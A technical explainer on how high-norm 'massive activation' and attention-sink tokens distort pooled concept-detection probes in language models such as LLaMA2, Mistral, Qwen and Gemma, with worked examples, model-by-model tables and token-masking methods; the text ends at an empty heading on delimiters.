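# Massive activations and attention-sink tokens as confounds in pooled concept detection

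## How concepts are detected by pooling over tokens, and what high-norm tokens are

Concept detection means reading a property of a text, such as whether it is toxic or deceptive, from a language model's internal numbers instead of from the words it produces. The detector is usually small, often a single vector, and it reuses numbers the model has already computed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built such detectors for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. The detectors performed as well as medium-sized language models acting as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Most such detectors combine readings from many positions in the text. In most models, a few of those positions have internal vectors far longer than the rest, and how much they distort the result depends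 on how the detector combines the readings.

### From token states to one score

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Many tokenizers put a beginning-of-sequence marker, the BOS token, in front. The model turns each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A token's vector after a given layer is its token state (papers also call it the hidden state or the activation). A text of 300 tokens therefore has 300 states at each layer.

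A concept direction is a vector w with as many coordinates as a token state. To score a state h, one takes the dot product w·h: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. The simplest recipe for finding w, DiffMean, needs no training:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean state of examples that express the concept, and μ⁻ is the mean state of examples that do not. Papers compute these means slightly differently. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, averages over all tokens of all positive texts at once, so longer texts have more weight. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) first reduces each text to one vector, then averages over texts. When the examples come in matched pairs, subtracting one mean from the other cancels whatever both members of a pair share, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and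 Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. The cancellation is exact only if the shared part has the same weight in both means.

So far, each token has its own score, but each label applies to a whole text. An annotator marks a reply as sycophantic without marking which tokens are. Wu and colleagues say they aggregate over tokens because they would otherwise have no text-level score to compare with the label. This aggregation is called pooling. State pooling combines the token states into one vector and scores that vector, while score pooling scores every token and then combines the scores.

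To illustrate the difference, suppose a complaint detector reads the text "Terrible soup again". Each token's state has only two coordinates, and the concept direction is w = (1, −1), so a token's score is its first coordinate minus its second.

| Token | State | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Terrible | (4, 1) | 3 |
| soup | (1, 5) | −4 |
| again | (1, 0) | 1 |

Take means first. The mean state is (2, 2), which scores 0. The mean of the three scores is (3 − 4 + 1)/3, also 0. This is no accident of the numbers. The dot product distributes over addition, so for n tokens

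w·((h₁ + … + hₙ)/n) = (w·h₁ + … + w·hₙ)/n

and the order of the two steps makes no difference. The identity needs a linear score. If the detector squashes each token's score through a curve before averaging, the two results come apart.

Pooling the scores and pooling the states give different results when the pooling takes a maximum. The highest token score is 3, from "Terrible". Both *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) and *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) define state pooling by maximum as taking the largest value in each coordinate separately. Here that gives (4, 5), which scores −1. The 4 comes from "Terrible" and the 5 from "soup", and no token in the text has the state (4, 5). If every weight in w were zero or positive, the pooled vector would score at least as high as the best token. With negative weights, which any fitted direction will have,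 it can score higher or lower than the best token. Two papers that both report "max pooling" may therefore have measured different quantities.

Some detectors take the maximum over tokens because a mean dilutes a concept that only a few tokens express. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the maximum to catch harmful content in a small portion of a long input. But the result then depends on a single token. McKenzie and colleagues note that taking the maximum biases a detector towards the most high-stakes token, and *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* warns that it is more sensitive to outliers.

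Most of these papers evaluate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. If two positive texts score 5 and 2 and two negative texts score 3 and 1, the positive text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 1,000 to every score doesn't change it.

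### Norms, massive activations and attention sinks

The norm of a state is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Because the coordinates are squared, large ones have a disproportionate effect on the norm. For example, a state with 4,096 coordinates, each of size 0.2, has a norm of 12.8. If one coordinate changes to 2,000, the norm rises to about 2,000, which is about 156 times as large, and the other 4,095 coordinates contribute almost nothing to it.

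In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a largest coordinate of about 2,000 against a median of about 0.2 in LLaMA2-7B, and they named such values massive activations. Their working criterion is a magnitude above 100 that is also at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state. Papers on detectors often use "activation" for a token's whole vector, but a massive activation is a single number in that vector. A high-norm token is one whose hidden state has a far larger norm than those of ordinary tokens because it holds one or more massive activations.

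An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention weight although its meaning does not call for it. A layer uses attention to move information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over the available tokens, which add up to 1, and takes a weighted sum. It does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the BOS token for a typical prompt. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, average the weight that each head gives to the first token across the text and report the share of heads whose average exceeds 0.3.

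In ordinary models the same few tokens tend to be both high-norm tokens and sinks, but experiments have separated the two properties. When the input is one token repeated, every position has the same state and holds massive activations, yet *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that the share of sink heads in LLaMA3-8B falls from 99% to zero, because attention spreads over all the copies. Sinks can also persist when activations are much smaller than usual, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* by training Llama-style models of 7 billion parameters from scratch. Their baseline had a largest activation of 3,818 and a sink share of 46.0%. Adding a normalization step at the output of each block cut the largest activation to 520 and left the sink share at 44.7%. Replacing normalization with a bounded function applied to each coordinate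 gave a largest activation of 153 and a sink share of 61.0%.

A token's influence on a pooled mean depends on the norm of its state, so a sink with an ordinary norm would count like any other token, however much attention it drew. The model is partly protected from large norms because, in the usual design, each block works on a normalized copy of the state, in which no coordinate can exceed the square root of the number of coordinates. A detector may lack this protection. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, read the residual stream before normalization, where the massive activations are still at full size.

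### Why a BOS token cannot express the concept

Standard language models use causal attention, in which the weighted sum at position i includes only positions 1 to i. At position 1 the sum has only one term, which has weight 1 because the weights must add up to 1. Attention at that position is therefore a fixed linear map, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues show. The feed-forward block, the other half of a layer, processes each position separately.

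The first token's starting vector depends only on which token it is. The first layer computes the token's new state from that vector alone, and each later layer uses only the previous layer's output for that token. If every text opens with the same BOS token, then at any given layer that token has the same state in every text, apart from rounding. Its concept score is therefore also the same in every text and cannot reflect whether the text that follows is a recipe or a threat.

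In *PoolBench*, Agarwal fitted classifiers for 17 concepts on the state of the first token only. The average AUROC was 0.5003 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.4981 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.5071 in Mistral-7B. She gives the same explanation, that the BOS token carries nothing specific to the passage. Because the input is identical every time, the small departures from 0.5 presumably come from the fitting procedure.

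The argument is weaker for tokenizers that add no BOS token, because the first token is then an ordinary word whose state depends on the word. That state doesn't depend on the rest of the text, but it can correlate with the label. If most of the positive examples are questions that open with "How", a detector can pick that up from position 1. Such words usually become high-norm tokens too. In seven Llama and Qwen models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. The large coordinates are then nearly constant, but their remaining variation can still matter. Over 100 sequences in LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues measured a mean of 2,556.8 for the largest coordinate, with a standard deviation of 141.0. That standard deviation is under 6% of the mean but about 700 times the size of a median coordinate, so variation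 in one outlier could swamp a concept signal spread over ordinary coordinates.

The way texts were assembled can also make them begin differently. If the positive examples went through a chat template and the negative ones are raw text, the first tokens may differ between the classes and reveal the label. More generally, the causal argument covers all the tokens that two texts share at the start, up to the first one that differs. After that point, even identical tokens can have different states. Bajwa and Poesio use this in their deception data. In each pair, one system prompt describes the assistant as honest and the other describes it as deceptive, but the assistant's answer begins with the same words. The states at these answer tokens differ because attention there draws on different instructions, and the detector learns from these differences.

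### Two ways to go wrong

In medicine, a confound usually means an outside factor associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, explains that an unaddressed confound may create a spurious association or obscure a real one. High-norm tokens can cause either problem in a detector. However, a token with exactly the same state in every text is not associated with anything, so calling it a confound stretches the medical definition.

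A false signal arises when the high-norm tokens differ between the classes for reasons unrelated to the concept. In some models, the first full stop in a text is also a high-norm token. Suppose a full stop is added to "Terrible soup again", and its state is (50, 0), with a score of 50. The mean score of the text rises from 0 to 12.5, although the text is no more of a complaint than before. If complaints in the test set end in full stops more often than the other texts do, the detector will seem to work. With a direction of the opposite sign, the same punctuation would lower the scores of complaints.

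A constant can also hide a real signal. If we add a BOS token with the state (60, 2), and so a score of 58, to the start of "Terrible soup again" and of a second three-token text whose scores add up to −3, their mean scores become 14.5 and 13.75. Both means are much higher than before, but "Terrible soup again" still ranks first, and the AUROC over texts of equal length would not change. If we pool scores by maximum instead, every text whose own tokens score below 58 gets a score of 58, including these two, and the AUROC is 0.5. If the BOS token had scored −58, it would not have affected the maximum. The effect of max pooling therefore depends on the sign and size of the BOS score, which is unrelated to the concept in any of the texts.

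Tokens that are the same in every text can dilute a pooled signal even if their scores aren't extreme. Bajwa and Poesio removed the chat-template tokens from their data on high-stakes requests for this reason, since these tokens were the same in both classes and made up 53% of a training row. A rule for which tokens to leave out is called a token mask. If the template tokens had the same scores in every text, including them in the mean would shrink the gap between two equally long texts to 47% of its size without changing which text scored higher. So dilution alone would not lower the AUROC, but it would make the gap easier for other variation between texts to obscure.

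Researchers are more likely to notice a false signal than a hidden one. They often discover a false signal when they run the detector on texts from another source, where the punctuation no longer correlates with the label. A hidden signal produces an AUROC near 0.5, which a researcher can easily take as evidence that the model does not represent the concept at that layer.

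## Which tokens carry massive activations in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and other models

High-norm tokens appear at different positions in different models, so they have to be located in each model before they can be excluded from a pooled score. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or newline also has them, and in Mixtral-8x7B, some occurrences of "and" and "of" do too. The tokenizer's settings also matter, because in some models adding a BOS token at the front shifts the massive activations to it from another token.

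### The original measurements

Sun, Chen and colleagues located the values by running models on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, a public collection of training text. Very few coordinates meet their criterion (a magnitude above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median). For a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B, the states of all the tokens together have about 40,000 coordinates, and at most four of them qualify. These were the largest magnitudes in three models:

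| Model | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477.3 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 50.5 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,014.5 | 467.8 | 0.3 |

Within a model, massive activations always occur at the same few coordinates. These are 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, and 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral-8x7B. The four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B therefore occur at two coordinates in each of two tokens.

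Sun, Chen and colleagues sort models into three classes by which tokens carry massive activations. In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token does. In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, the first token and the first full stop or newline do, but later full stops and newlines don't. LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 have massive activations at the first token, at delimiters including commas, and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "from" and "of". LLaMA2-70B also has them at numerals such as "2", but only in certain contexts, for example dates. In Mixtral-8x7B, most of these tokens come early in the sequence, even when it is 4,096 tokens long. Fine-tuning for chat hardly changed the sizes or positions of massive activations, except that the newline in Mixtral-8x7B lost them.

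Researchers who compress models had already described a similar but distinct phenomenon, "outlier features", which are coordinates that are large at many tokens. LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them is a coordinate that holds massive activations. Leaving a handful of tokens out of pooling does not remove the effect of outlier features, because they are large at many of the remaining tokens.

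Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what massive activations do by changing them only at the layer where they first appear and letting the later layers compute as usual. When they set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's perplexity on WikiText, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.47 to infinity. Its average accuracy on five question-answering tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing four median-sized activations did no damage. Replacing the four massive activations with their averages over the 100 sequences left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. LLaMA2-13B showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 71.94% normally, 37.50% with zeros and 71.92% with averages.

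So the model depends on these values being present but makes almost no use of how they vary between texts. They act like a constant stored in the token states during training, and a detector whose score depends on them mostly measures that constant. The test covers only the massive coordinates, so it doesn't rule out useful information in the thousands of other coordinates at the same tokens, which matters particularly for delimiters. The model's dependence on these values is also not a reason to keep high-norm tokens in a pool, because a detector uses a copy of the states and leaving a token out doesn't affect the model.

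### How a token acquires massive activations

The process starts with attention. The first token can attend only to itself, while every later token can mix in material from the tokens before it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special*, work out what mixing does to the length of the output. Suppose the vectors that attention averages all have length 1 and share a common component, so that any two of them have an expected dot product of α². If a token gives them weights p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1, the expected squared length of the average is

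α² + (1 − α²)(p₁² + p₂² + …)

For the first token, the only weight is 1, so the squared length is 1. Averaging vectors that point in different directions cancels part of them. With α² = 0.3 and equal weights on ten tokens, the squared weights sum to 0.1 and the squared length is 0.37, so the length is about 0.61. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, Peng and colleagues measured an average output length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at position 64.

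The gap between 0.87 and 0.82 is far too small to explain why one token's state becomes hundreds of times larger than its neighbour's. The output's direction probably explains most of the difference. An unmixed output points in a similar direction whatever the text, and a later block can respond to that direction. Peng and colleagues cite an intervention that fits this account, in which blocking a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens is enough to turn it into an attention sink.

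The amplification happens in the feed-forward block of an early layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues analysed the weights of this block in LLaMA2-7B. The block computes two lists of several thousand numbers from the normalized state, passes one list through a curve, multiplies the lists entry by entry, and maps the products back to the size of a state. For high-norm tokens the curve leaves its inputs nearly unchanged. For the products that matter, the weights behind the two factors point in almost the same direction, so each product is close to the square of a single dot product. The block's contribution to coordinate k is then roughly

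λₖ (s·h̃)²

where h̃ is the normalized state, s is a direction of length 1, and λₖ is a constant that is exceptionally large for only a few coordinates. Since h̃ has length √d for a state with d coordinates, the squared dot product equals d times the squared cosine of the angle between h̃ and s. Take d = 4,096. A state with a cosine of 0.9 gives about 3,300, while a state with a cosine of 1/64, which is typical for unrelated directions, gives 1. A difference in direction thus becomes a difference of three orders of magnitude in size.

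All the affected coordinates share nearly the same direction s, so they become large together and in fixed proportions. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest values have a ratio of 1.69 and the next two a ratio of 1.68, which fits this pattern if each pair belongs to one token.

The residual stream then preserves these values, because the middle blocks typically add amounts to these coordinates that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the existing values. Near the end of the stack, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

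Some delimiters also develop massive activations because the model processes them much like the first token. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the starting vectors of full stops and newlines line up with the learned scaling factors of the normalization step, so they are unusually large after normalization. In many early attention heads, the delimiter then attends mostly to itself. Its attention output therefore contains little from other tokens, as at the first position, and the feed-forward block amplifies it in the same way. This account does not by itself explain why only the first full stop develops massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, since later full stops start with the same vector.

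The early feed-forward block is usually the source of massive activations, but they can arise without it. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the responsible block from Qwen3-4B, and large values still appeared in the middle layers, although they faded in later ones. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with only attention blocks, and its largest activation still reached 637, building up over many layers. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* offers an explanation for why training keeps producing these activations. In both small transformers and full-size models, it traces attention sinks, large token states and unusually small value vectors (the vectors that attention averages) to a mechanism of mutual reinforcement during training.

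Giving a model another way to switch attention off can greatly reduce massive activations and attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues added gates that scale each attention output according to the current state. With one gate per channel, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 202 and the share of sink heads fell from 46.0% to 4.5%, with no loss in prediction quality. A model with these gates may have no high-norm tokens to mask.

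### At which layers they appear and fade

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear after layer 2 of 32, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and then disappear. The table gives the layer whose feed-forward block first adds the values and the layers that cancel them, converted from the block numbers that Sun, Canziani and colleagues report:

| Model | Layers in total | Values appear | Values cancelled |
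|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

Massive activations will therefore be at full size in any middle layer of these models that a detector reads. Reading the last layer instead may not avoid them, because Shi and colleagues found that the first token in Qwen3-4B again has massive activations within the last two layers.

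Papers sometimes disagree about the layer where massive activations emerge. Shi and colleagues report layer 6 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 for its Instruct version, whereas Peng and colleagues found that the first token of Llama-3.1-8B already has a large norm and a fixed direction after two layers. Shi and colleagues may be identifying the largest jump, and Peng and colleagues the first clear rise. If a detector reads layers 3 to 6 of this model, it is safer to assume that high-norm tokens are already present.

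### Mistral, Qwen and Gemma

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments without a BOS token. When they added one, the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B stayed at the same positions, including the first, which now held the BOS token instead of a word. In Mixtral-8x7B, some massive activations moved from other positions to the BOS token.

Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, placed a BOS token at the start, middle or end of a short text that begins with "Summer". In Mistral-7B without a BOS token, the first full stop had the massive activations and "Summer" did not. With a BOS token at the start, that token had them and the full stop no longer did. With the BOS token somewhere after the full stop, both had them. Whether the tokenizer adds a BOS token at the start can therefore change which token in a text has the high norm.

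This contradicts the classification by Sun, Chen and colleagues, who list the first token among the positions for Mistral-7B. It is also hard to reconcile with another part of *House of Cards*, where Oh and colleagues name the first word as an attention sink in the same model. Peng and colleagues tested a later version, Mistral-7B-v0.3, on 1,024 texts. Removing the BOS token cut the share of sink heads from 87% to 2%. In Llama-3.1-8B the share fell only from 94% to 89%, and the loss was confined to the first two layers. Peng and colleagues measured attention, not activation size, but their results support the view that an ordinary first word in Mistral usually has no special role. They attribute the difference between the models to training with a sliding attention window, in which the first token soon drops out of view, so the model learns to rely on the BOS token itself instead of its position.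 They did not test this explanation by training a model with and without the window.

In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, a token's position determines whether it develops massive activations, and its identity hardly matters. The model has no BOS token, so its first token is whatever the text begins with. Shi and colleagues tested it on commonsense questions, mathematics problems, logic puzzles and passages to continue, ranging from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens. The first token developed massive activations at layer 7 every time, and its state then pointed in nearly the same direction for every input.

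In Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b, whether a token carries massive activations depends on the token's identity, not its position. Oh and colleagues found massive activations at the BOS token wherever they put it, and none without a BOS token. In Gemma-2-27b, all tokens have noticeably large values in some coordinates, and a BOS token's values are more than ten times larger than the others', but only when it comes first. In the Gemma models, the values grow over many layers and then shrink, instead of jumping suddenly at one layer.

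The following table combines these results. Several entries are based on a single short text per model, so they can guide where to look for massive activations but may not hold for other texts.

| Model | Without a BOS token | With a BOS token in front |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | First token; first full stop or newline | BOS; first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B, Phi-3 | First token | BOS |
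| Llama-3-8B | First token | BOS |
| Mistral-7B | First full stop, according to Oh and colleagues; also the first token and some words, according to Sun, Chen and colleagues | BOS |
| Gemma-2-2b, Gemma-2-9b | None | BOS |
| Gemma-2-27b | Large values at all tokens | BOS, far above the rest |
| Qwen3-4B | First token | Not applicable |

### Four ways to build a token mask

A token mask should exclude the high-norm tokens and keep as much of the rest of the text as possible. The judgements below are based on the published positions of these tokens, not on an experiment that compared masks.

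The simplest mask selects tokens by identity and drops every occurrence of those on a list, such as the BOS token, the full stop and the newline. Dropping the BOS token is enough for Llama-3-8B and the smaller Gemma-2 models, even if it appears in the middle of a text. This fails for Qwen3-4B, where the high-norm token can be any word. Adding delimiters to the list removes the high-norm full stop in LLaMA2-7B, but it also removes every later full stop, although those have ordinary norms and may hold information about the sentence they end. No list is right for LLaMA2-70B, because the numeral "2" has a high norm in some contexts and an ordinary one in others.

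Dropping the first token removes the massive activations in LLaMA2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-3 and Qwen3-4B, and it takes one line of code and discards only one token. In LLaMA2-7B, it leaves the first full stop or newline in the pool, with or without a BOS token. It works worst in Mistral-7B without a BOS token, where evidence from Oh and colleagues suggests that it removes a harmless word and keeps the full stop. If a paper reports dropping the first token in Mistral but doesn't mention the BOS setting, readers can't tell whether this removed the problem.

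A shared-prefix mask drops the tokens that all texts have in common at the start, up to the first token that differs. These tokens have the same states in every text, so dropping them loses no information about how the texts differ. In chat data, the prefix covers the opening template tokens and any fixed system prompt. This could solve the problem in LLaMA2-7B. If the prefix contains a full stop or a newline, that token should carry the massive activations instead of a delimiter in the user's text. In Qwen3-4B, the mask does nothing for raw texts that open with different words, because they have no shared prefix and the first word stays in. A single test example with a different system prompt shortens the prefix, so its length has to be set using all the data or derived from the template.

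The last option is to measure the norm of every token state at the layer in question and drop any token above a threshold. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest activations alone give the first token a norm of about 3,040, and the next two give the full stop about 930. With a median coordinate of 0.2, ordinary states should have norms in the tens. A threshold of ten times the typical norm would drop both tokens and keep the rest. The same rule finds the full stop in Mistral-7B, the first word in Qwen3-4B and the occasional "and" in Mixtral-8x7B, and it works without knowledge of the tokenizer.

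An absolute norm cut-off for masking tokens does not carry over between models, because activation sizes depend on how a model was trained. Sun, Canziani and colleagues got largest activations from 1,447 to 12,275 in the same architecture by changing only the learning rate or the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. A cut-off relative to the median can fail on short texts. If a text consists of a BOS token with a norm of 3,040 and one word with a norm of 20, the median is 1,530, so the BOS token is only about twice the median and stays in. Taking the median over many texts avoids this. In Gemma-2-27b all tokens have large norms, so the BOS token may fall close to the cut-off. Norms also have to be measured before normalization, because if every state has been rescaled to the same length, no token exceeds the others and the mask removes nothing.

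A sensible procedure combines a positional mask with a norm threshold. The mask drops the shared prefix, if there is one, and the first real token. To check whether the mask is enough, one can compute token norms for a few dozen texts at the layer the detector will read, then print the remaining tokens whose norms exceed ten times the median. If there are none, the mask is sufficient for that model, layer and tokenizer setting. If full stops appear, a norm threshold removes the affected ones and keeps the rest. The printed list is also worth publishing because it is more informative than the phrase "special tokens excluded".

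### A doubled BOS token and left padding

A mask that looks correct can fail because of an ordinary mistake in preparing the input with a chat template. The template turns a conversation into a single string, and for many models that string already begins with the BOS token. If the software then passes the string to a tokenizer that adds another, the text starts with two BOS tokens.

In models such as Llama and Mistral, the second copy ends up with the same state as the first. Position affects only the attention weights, and any weighted average of two identical vectors is that same vector. The text now has two high-norm tokens, and a mask that drops only the first position leaves one of them in the pool. If only one class went through the template, the leftover token appears only in that class and becomes a false signal.

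Someone reading a model's replies would probably not notice a single extra BOS token. Peng and colleagues repeated the token on purpose and measured the average prediction loss over the rest of each text. Going from one copy to two raised the loss from 2.66 to 2.68 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.22 to 3.27 in Llama-3.2-1B. Eight copies raised it to 2.93 and 3.92, respectively. Counting the BOS tokens in the tokenized input reveals the error, and configuring the tokenizer not to add special tokens fixes it. Masking by token identity removes both copies even if the error isn't fixed, and so does masking the shared prefix if every text has the same number of BOS tokens.

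The other mistake is to drop the first column of a left-padded batch in order to remove the BOS tokens. Software gives the texts in a batch equal length by adding padding tokens to the shorter ones, often on the left so that all the texts end at the same place. If one text has eight tokens and another has five, each beginning with a BOS token, the shorter text gets three padding tokens and its BOS token moves to fourth place. The padding is excluded from attention, so that BOS token still attends only to itself and still acquires massive activations. Dropping the first column removes the longer text's BOS token but leaves the shorter text's in the data.

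The contamination then depends on a text's length relative to the others in its batch, so the same text can get a different score in a different batch. Using the attention mask, which marks the positions that hold real tokens, avoids this problem. The first real token is at the first position the mask marks as real, and padding should be removed before comparing prefixes or computing a median norm.

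## Mean pooling with the first token included: text length mistaken for a concept

A first token that has the same state in every text can still make texts score differently, because mean pooling divides its contribution by the number of tokens. A detector that scores the mean state can therefore rank texts by length. If the positive examples are shorter or longer than the negative ones, this ranking looks like concept detection.

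### Why the pooled vector reveals the length

Let s be the state of the first token at the layer in question, and let r be the mean of the other n − 1 states. The mean over all n tokens is

m = s/n + (1 − 1/n) r

To see how much of m lies along s, take its dot product with a vector of length 1 that points the same way as s. Write S for the norm of s and c for the component of r in that direction. The component of m is then

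S/n + (1 − 1/n) c = c + (S − c)/n

For a high-norm token, S is far larger than c, so the component shrinks as n grows. Anyone who knows S and c can solve for n from the component without knowing the text's content.

The derivation requires s to be the same in every text. This is exactly true if every text starts with the same BOS token, and nearly true in some models without one. Over 100 sequences in LLaMA2-13B, Sun, Chen and colleagues measured a mean of −1,277.5 for the largest coordinate and a standard deviation of 14.6, or about 1%, and a 1% error in s shifts the inferred length by about 1%. Qwen models have no BOS token, and *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that their first state varies with the input. However, Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B this state points in nearly the same direction every time, so the effect probably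 still occurs there, but less exactly.

Averages can also reveal text length when no token has a high norm. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) averaged the word vectors of Wikipedia sentences and trained a classifier to sort the averages into eight ranges of sentence length. The classifier was right 45% to 65% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common range. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly. Adi and colleagues believe one of the main reasons is the norm of the average, which shrinks in longer sentences because vectors centred on zero cancel out.

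A concept direction can't register that kind of shrinkage on average, because if the word vectors are centred on zero, their mean has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, whatever the length of the sentence. Including a first token with a huge, constant state makes the expected dot product depend on length, and even the simplest linear detector responds to that.

### An example with invented numbers

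Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first token has a coordinate of 3,000 along the direction of s, and that the other tokens have independent coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. No token expresses any concept. The pooled coordinate of a 100-token text then averages 3,000/100 = 30, with a standard deviation of 10 × √99/100, or about 1. For a 120-token text, it averages 25, with a standard deviation of about 0.9.

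If the shorter texts are the positive class, the AUROC is the probability that a draw around 30 exceeds a draw around 25. The gap of 5 is 3.7 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws, so the AUROC is above 0.99. For texts of 100 and 105 tokens, a difference of one short clause, the gap is only 1.4, about the same as that standard deviation, and the AUROC is 0.85.

Texts within a real class vary in length. If lengths in both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 tokens, many texts in the "short" class are longer than many in the "long" class. The AUROC then falls towards the probability that a random text from the short class is shorter than a random text from the long class.

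| Average lengths | Average pooled coordinates | AUROC if every text has the average length | AUROC if lengths vary by 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 120 | 30 and 25 | above 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 100 and 105 | 30 and 28.6 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

The effect is also weaker when the texts are longer but differ in length by the same ratio. The first token's contribution shrinks as 1/n, while the noise from the other tokens shrinks only as 1/√n. For texts of exactly 1,000 and 1,200 tokens, the AUROC is 0.88 instead of above 0.99.

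A standard deviation of 10 probably overstates the noise for a model like LLaMA2-7B. Its ordinary token states should have norms in the tens, spread over 4,096 coordinates, so they are likely to vary less than that along any one direction. With less noise, even smaller differences in length would separate the classes, though the overlap between the two length distributions would still limit the AUROC.

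### How length gets into a DiffMean direction

So far, the detector has looked straight along s, which nobody would choose to do. A DiffMean direction can acquire a component along s from the training data. Take the version that averages over all the tokens of a class at once, as AxBench does. If the positive texts have an average length of L⁺, one token in every L⁺ is a first token, so the class mean is

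μ⁺ = s/L⁺ + (1 − 1/L⁺) r⁺

where r⁺ is now the mean of all the other tokens in the class. The same holds for the negative class, and subtracting gives

w = s(1/L⁺ − 1/L⁻) + (1 − 1/L⁺) r⁺ − (1 − 1/L⁻) r⁻

The first term contains no information about the concept. It vanishes only if the two average lengths are equal.

In the same invented example, suppose the positive texts have 120 tokens and the negative ones 100. The first term then has a component of 3,000 × (1/120 − 1/100) = −5 along s. Suppose the classes also differ in a real concept. Along a second axis, perpendicular to s, the ordinary tokens of positive texts average 3 units higher, again with a standard deviation of 10 per token. With enough training texts, w is close to (−5, 3). The average scores of the two classes then differ by about 5² + 3² = 34 points, 25 of which come from length. The length term adds to the gap in the training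 data whichever class is longer, because DiffMean always orients w so that the positive training texts score higher on average.

On new texts, the same term can hide the concept. Suppose that both classes in the test set average 110 tokens, with a standard deviation of 20. The concept still contributes a gap of 9 points, but variation in length now spreads the scores within each class by about 28 points, so the AUROC is about 0.6. Leaving the first token out of both fitting and scoring would have raised it to about 0.99. A detector that looked nearly perfect on the training data is therefore close to useless on the test data, even though the model represents the concept clearly.

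The version of DiffMean that Agarwal uses gives every text equal weight, so the coefficient of s is the difference between the two classes' averages of 1/n. Equal average lengths no longer guarantee that this coefficient is zero. Suppose every positive text has 100 tokens, while half the negative texts have 50 and half have 150. Both classes average 100 tokens, but the average of 1/n is 0.0100 for the positives and 0.0133 for the negatives. This gives w a component of −10 along s, twice as large as in the previous example.

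The size of the term that text length adds to w depends on the layer. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the first token's norm jumps by factors of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers of six models. In the last layers, the ratio between massive activations and ordinary values falls from above 1,000 to below 10. If an ordinary token state has norm R and the first token has norm 1,000R, average text lengths of 100 and 120 tokens add a term of norm 1.67R to w. That is larger than an ordinary state, and almost certainly larger than the part of w that reflects the concept. If the first token's norm is only 10R, the term is R/60 and may hardly matter. Moving to the last layers has a drawback, though, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that linear classifiers were most accurate between 25% and 75% of the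 way through the model, where the first token's norm is largest. Rescaling every state to the same norm before pooling would also shrink the term.

### Delimiters, punctuation and layout

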